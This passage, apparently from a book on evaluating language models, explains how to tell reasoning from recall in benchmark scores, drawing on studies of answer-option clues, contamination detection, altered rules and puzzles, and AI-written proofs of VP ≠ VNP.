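In medical tests, models usually choose an answer from a list, and the list itself can reveal the right one. Maxime Griot and colleagues showed this in 2024 with an imaginary gland called the Glianorex. They had GPT-4 write a textbook about it, then tested models on multiple-choice questions based on that text. The models never saw the textbook, so they couldn't know its facts.

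Guessing among four options would score 25 percent. In the version of the study published in 2025, the models averaged 64 percent, while physicians scored 27 percent. The models must have used clues in the questions and options. A correct option may be more detailed than the others, or contain terms that fit the question better. Language models wrote the material, so other models may also be unusually good at spotting which option a model would make correct. Questions written by people might contain fewer clues.

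These clues make it harder to estimate what a model knows. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and gets a share *g* of the rest right without knowledge, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so

*k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

A score of 90 percent suggests that the model knows 87 percent of the answers if it guesses the rest at random (*g* = 0.25). If clues would let it score 64 percent without any knowledge, the same 90 percent suggests that it knows only 72 percent.

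An invented instrument therefore prevents recall of the facts but doesn't guarantee that a correct answer comes from reasoning. Testers can avoid the problem by asking for a number or a short written answer. If they need options, they should test the model once without the altered rule. A score well above chance means that the options contain clues to the answer. One of the wrong options should be the answer the model would give from recall, as with the false statements about tax owed.

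### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the answer options instead of the facts. They took questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

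All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least, at about 9 and 16 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost about 38. Bedi and colleagues asked whether high scores on medical tests reflect reasoning or recognition of familiar patterns. Losses this large suggest that many correct answers depended on seeing the expected option.

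But the replacement also changes the task, because a model now has to reject every remaining option instead of just recognising the best one. Medical questions often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step, and one of the remaining options may be a reasonable second choice. A model that picks it may have reasoned well about the patient but taken "best" to mean the best on the list. Exam writers also seldom make "none" the correct answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it.

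The change doesn't separate reasoning from recall very well either. A model that had memorised the original answer could notice that it was missing and correctly choose "None of the other answers". It is also hard to tell what caused a wrong answer, because the researchers removed the option that a model relying on memory would have chosen.

A simple control would replace one of the wrong options with "None of the other answers" and leave the correct one in place. If accuracy still falls, the phrase itself is distracting the model. Comparing accuracy on the two versions would show how much it depends on the correct option being there.

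A better test of recall would keep all the options and change the facts or the rule. Amoxicillin is a usual treatment for a streptococcal sore throat. If the patient has a severe penicillin allergy, the correct answer becomes another listed drug, such as azithromycin, and amoxicillin becomes the recall answer. Doctors already follow this exception, so a model could have memorised it too. To rule that out, the question could state that a fictional clinic uses azithromycin first and keeps amoxicillin for patients who can't take azithromycin, then ask which drug the policy requires for a patient with no allergies. A model that answers "amoxicillin" gives the usual medical advice instead of applying the policy.

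## What a gap, or no gap, lets you conclude

Suppose four models each answer 100 pairs of card questions. In each pair, the base question uses the original "whichever is greater" clause, and the variant uses "whichever is lesser".

| Model | Base items right | Variants right | Recall answers on variants | Other errors on variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 95 | 70 | 28 | 2 |
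| C | 95 | 70 | 2 | 28 |
| D | 30 | 28 | 5 | 67 |

Each of these results has several possible explanations, and a further test can usually rule some of them out.

### No gap

Model A probably applies the clause in the prompt, since most of its answers to the variants would be recall answers if it relied on the clause it remembered. But the "lesser" clause may be less new than the tester thinks, or the test may have too few templates to detect a small gap. Model A may also remember the original answers but not need them, because it can work out both versions when it has room to reason.

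Training on similar variants is harder to rule out. The next test should change the rule in a way that no published test has, such as taking the average of the two amounts, and should apply the "lesser" clause to something else, such as a loan's early-repayment fee. If model A still does well, it has a general skill, and it hardly matters whether that skill came from training on variants. If its score collapses, it had learned to answer only one kind of test question.

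### Practice on similar questions

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such practice can help. They searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems in a set from programming contests. The best standard filter they tried would have removed only 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

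They then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, both on that half and on the half not used in training. In three models, even with only four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unused half was 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates.

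The model's score on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28 percent, which suggests it had learned something specific to MuSR. That control is weak, because guessing would score about 24 percent and the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. Practice did carry over in another case, where training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy on a different programming test from 55 to 67 percent.

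Once a tester publishes a card template, later models may do well on every question it can produce, even those with new numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a program that writes new versions of school mathematics problems on every run. This makes the wording harder to memorise, but not the answers, which stay the same.

Keeping the template private is safer, but a private test can still resemble public ones. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on coloured-grid puzzles, scores entries on private puzzles and still believes that models have overfitted to them. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning about one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the competition's colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. The model evidently knew the format, but nobody knows how much this helped its score. Private questions can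 also leak during testing. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) warns that one of the competition's hidden sets carries this risk because testers have sent it to commercial models.

Writing new rules does more to prevent recall than writing new questions. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's latest test, which has 135 small game-like environments that people designed by hand. The player has to work out the rules of each. Someone testing models on contracts could similarly write a few clauses with a new structure for each round and publish them only after retiring them.

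### A gap made up of recall answers

Memory is the obvious explanation for model B's errors, but the model may instead have missed the word "lesser", taken it for a misprint, or copied the $15 from the prompt.

A comprehension question tests the first of these, a notice that the terms may be unusual tests the second, and a balance of $1,000 tests the third. If model B correctly identifies which amount the clause selects, is given the notice and still gives the recall answer of $20, memory is by far the best explanation.

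The responses are worth reading because the grader may mark a model wrong even when it has helpfully pointed out the odd word and given both possible payments. A model that corrects the clause without saying so is as dangerous to a lender as one that never read it.

Even clear evidence of recall applies only to the clauses and prompts tested. Model B may remember card agreements because thousands of them are online, and it may still read an unfamiliar kind of lease correctly. Testing it on altered versions of both common and rare types of contract would show whether it relies on recall more when the type is common.

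### A gap made up of other errors

Model C may have scored lower on the variants because they are harder or ambiguous, or because their answer key is wrong. After checking the key, the tester should give the model an invented instrument that requires the same steps. If it makes as many errors there as on the variants, memory of the original isn't needed to explain the gap.

Some of these errors may still come partly from recall. For example, Alice's altered tax bracket changed both the edge and the fixed amount, and a model may use one of the new figures but recall the original value of the other.

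| Fixed amount used | Bracket edge used | Alice's tax |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | $6,159.36 (correct) |
| Old | Old | $6,620.86 (recall answer) |
| Old | New | $5,626.86 |
| New | Old | $7,153.36 |

A grader that looks only for the full recall answer would count the last two as ordinary mistakes. The program that makes the answer key can also compute these mixtures, and an exact match with one of them is good evidence of partial recall.

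A gap can also come from how the tester chose the variants. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when software runs. GPT-5.4 answered all 58 original questions correctly, but only 43.1 percent of the altered ones. However, the researchers had searched for alterations that would make GPT-5.4 fail, and the 33 they found account for its whole drop. Two other models lost 24.2 and 22.5 points on the same questions. Those drops are more informative because the researchers didn't choose the alterations to make those models fail, though the search may have found questions that are hard for models in general.

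### Failure on both

You can conclude almost nothing from Model D's gap of 2 points, because the model can't do the task even with the original clause. It may lack the skill, the extract may omit something it needs, the prompt may not let it work through the problem before answering, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers.

The next step is to make the base item easier until the model can pass it. Giving the model a calculator or a solver shows whether arithmetic is the obstacle, as it was for GPT-4o when it calculated tax owed. The variants are worth testing only once the model passes the base item.

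Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Memorization*, when they tested nine models on puzzles about what different people know. Five of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46 and 52 percent on the standard version of a famous puzzle, where guessing yes or no would score about 50. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so any model that didn't reason before writing had to answer at once. The researchers left these five out of their main analysis, which was right for a study of alterations. Someone would have to let the models reason first to find out whether they could solve the puzzle at all.

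### Matching a puzzle to a known type

One objection to the whole method is that reasoning and recall may not be separate. In the rest of their study, Gabay and colleagues argue that a model often recognises a new puzzle as a familiar type and applies the solution for that type. On this view, verbatim memory is the extreme case, in which the model has seen exactly the same puzzle before.

In the famous puzzle, ten children have been playing outside, and each can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether their own is. If only one child is muddy, that child sees no mud and knows in the first round. The others know in the second round that they are clean. More generally, if *k* children are muddy and the father says that at least *q* are, the muddy children know in round

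*k* − *q* + 1

and the clean ones know a round later. A model that has learned this pattern doesn't need to think through what each child knows.

Gabay and colleagues varied the puzzle's story and, separately, which of the others each person can see. They used three classic stories and four new ones, such as gymnasts who know which of the others reached a final. In some versions, each person sees only a random selection of the others. The formula then fails, and the solver has to list the possible arrangements and eliminate those that conflict with each round of answers. They used 100 puzzles for each combination of story and view, or 1,400 in all.

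The table lists each remaining model's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the puzzles whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no".

| Model | Classic stories, full view | New stories, full view | Classic stories, partial view | New stories, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
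| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

With a full view, new stories made almost no difference, so these models weren't relying on familiar wording. With a partial view, all four did much worse. Gabay and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on the familiar pattern and have limited ability to work out who knows what.

The drop alone can't establish that, because the partial-view puzzles are also harder. The researchers acknowledge this but correctly reply that the same basic procedure solves both kinds. Still, the formula is a legitimate shortcut, and people would also do worse without it. Guessing between yes and no would score about 0.5, so GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 suggests that it usually answered "I don't know".

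GPT-5's results are better evidence of interference. With a partial view, it scored 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones. The puzzles were logically identical, so extra difficulty can't explain the difference. The familiar stories may have led the model towards a method that no longer worked. But GPT-5-nano did better on the classic stories, so the effect isn't general.

If a model knows a card clause as a form with blanks for a percentage, a dollar amount and the word "greater" or "lesser", it can answer a variant correctly by filling in the blanks from the prompt. That counts as reasoning under the definition used so far, since every term comes from the text, but it may not extend to a clause that doesn't fit the form.

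A tester should therefore change the structure of the rule as well as its terms. The new clause might set the payment at $15 plus 2 percent of any balance over $400. On a $600 balance, the payment would be $19, compared with $15 under the original clause and $12 under the "lesser" version. The tester can then use the same formula in an unfamiliar setting, such as a fee for storing goods. If a model fails only on the card version, its training on card terms is probably interfering, but if it fails in both settings, it has trouble with the formula itself.

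### Asking for the answer without the reasoning

If a model can work out every answer, its answers may not show what it has memorised. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by making the model answer at once. With models they can run themselves, they start the response with "The final answer is", so the model has to give the number next. With commercial models, they add an instruction to give only the answer.

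Some models can solve problems without writing anything down, so the researchers also need new versions of the questions for comparison. They reword each question and change its numbers, but keep the steps and the size of the numbers the same. One language model writes the new version, and two others must agree that its answer is correct. When people checked 100 new versions from each of two mathematics sets, they found 99 in each set correct and judged more than 90 to be as difficult as the originals.

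Lan and colleagues first tried the method on two models whose makers say they trained them on problems from GSM8K and MATH. For comparison, they used GSM1k, the newer set that Zhang and colleagues wrote. The table shows the percentage of problems the models answered correctly without reasoning.

| Model | MATH: original | MATH: reworded | MATH: new numbers | GSM1k: original | GSM1k: new numbers |
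|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 22.2 |

Both models did much better on the MATH problems they had trained on than on the renumbered versions, even after rewording. They showed no clear difference between original and renumbered problems on GSM1k, which they hadn't seen. This is a convincing check because the test detected memorization only on the problems the models had trained on.

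When the researchers let Qwen2.5-Math reason in full, the gap disappeared. The model solved 95.8 percent of a sample of GSM8K training problems and 96.2 percent of the renumbered ones. Lan and colleagues describe this as reasoning masking memorisation. It could equally be described as the model no longer needing its memory, since it solved the new problems just as well. The probe detects what a model remembers, while an ordinary variant test shows whether the model depends on that memory when it can reason in full.

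They convert the *p*-value of each comparison into a "contamination confidence":

*B* = 1/(−*e* × *p* × ln *p*)

*C* = *B*/(*B* + 1)

This applies when *p* is below about 0.37. Above that, *C* is 0.5, which means there is no evidence of contamination. A *p*-value of 0.05 gives a *C* of only 0.71, which is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds before the test.

The method also detected contamination that the researchers had deliberately tried to hide. They trained two models on six reworded versions of half the questions in a test. The method's confidence that the model was contaminated was close to 1 for that half and no higher than 0.64 for the other. They then trained a model on three reworded and three renumbered versions of each question. Without reasoning, it still answered 39.2 percent of the originals correctly, compared with 28.6 percent of a new renumbered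 set, which gave a confidence of 0.987. Training on variants therefore doesn't always remove the traces of the original. If it did, and the model could solve any new version equally well, Lan and colleagues would consider that a real ability.

GPT-4o showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, getting 38.0 percent of the originals right but only 32.9 percent of the renumbered versions. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6 and 37.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, so the researchers draw no conclusion about its training. They also warn that the experiment's instructions may stop working on commercial models as companies train those models more heavily to reason, though the two GPT models followed them at least 93 percent of the time.

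A tester can ask for immediate answers to rule variants too. With the "lesser" clause and a balance of $1,000, a model might answer $20 immediately but $15 after reasoning. That would suggest that it recalls the original clause but can apply the altered one when it reasons, and that users should let it reason even when they are in a hurry.

### Later questions and traces of training

Questions written after a model's knowledge cutoff can't have leaked into its training data, but most new card agreements reuse old clauses. A new amendment to a law is more useful, because no reader would take it for a misprint. The tester supplies the new text and counts the answers that still follow the old law. This test doesn't work for newer models that have trained on the amendment.

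Comparing scores on old and new questions is less reliable, because the new questions may also be harder or cover a different subject. A better test is to alter both old and new texts and compare the gap between original and altered scores in each group.

Researchers also try to infer from a model's outputs whether it trained on a particular text. One way is to have the model pick the original from among paraphrases, as in the quiz on tax cases. Another, called membership inference, measures how well the model predicts the text, assuming that it predicts familiar text better.

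*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five such measures on seven models with different training cutoffs, using 42,800 short prompts about share prices from 2019 to 2024. For each prompt, the researchers checked whether the measures could identify the models whose training data covered that date. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a model whose data covered the date above one whose data didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. On the raw scores, the AUC reached 0.99. But the newer models also gave almost any text a higher probability than the older ones did. When the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUC fell to chance level, between 0.487 and 0.537.

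One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to show a difference between dates before and after its cutoff, with an AUC of 0.93. If memory were the cause, the difference should also appear between dates just before and just after the cutoff. But for dates within three months of the cutoff, the AUC was 0.38, so gradual changes over time probably produced the original result.

The March 2026 version of the study reported that filtering out suspect forecasts greatly improved trading returns. The researchers withdrew that claim after finding several errors, including that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. The study used small models and short, formulaic prompts, so its results don't show that membership inference always fails. Gao and colleagues measure lookahead by asking the model directly what happened on a date, and Roy and colleagues note that this avoids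 one of the faults they found in their own scores.

Tests for whether a model has seen a benchmark can fail on models trained to reason. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions with worked solutions. Some detectors could identify the questions at first, the best with an AUC of about 0.89, but all did worse after the models had further training that rewarded correct answers. When the researchers contaminated models that could already reason well, most detectors were close to guessing. These models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw a test, and even a positive result wouldn't show that the model answered from memory.

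### What new proofs settle

A gap on card clauses or school problems can't show that language models are unable to reason. That claim covers every task, so one clear success refutes it, and there were several in mathematics in 2026. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP in November.

The theorem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains. If the rows are 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3, or −2. The permanent has a plus sign instead, so it is 10. A quick method exists for computing the determinant of a large table, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably quick method, using only addition and multiplication, exists for the permanent. Like the hard edits in MATH-Perturb,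 this small change of sign means the old method no longer works.

Nobody had proved the conjecture, so there was no finished proof to memorise. A model can write a convincing argument that is wrong, but both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version of Claude's 70-page proof is about 73,000 lines long.

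Recall can still contribute to such work. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an OpenAI proof of a theorem in quantum computing that he had proved only in a weaker form in 2016. The proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that he thinks specialists in other areas of mathematics probably already knew. Human mathematicians work in a similar way. Using known methods to reach a result that nobody had proved is still reasoning, which supports Gabay and colleagues' view that reasoning and recall overlap.

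These proofs don't show that a model will read an unusual contract correctly. An internal research model at Anthropic produced Claude's proof, and a lender may be using a smaller model with little time to reason. Proving VP ≠ VNP is extremely hard, but there is no well-known wrong answer that a model could mistake for the right one. The card question takes only two lines of arithmetic, but it is easy to miss that one word of a familiar clause has changed. Lean also rejects any proof with a faulty step, while someone has to reread the agreement to catch a $20 payment where the clause requires $15.
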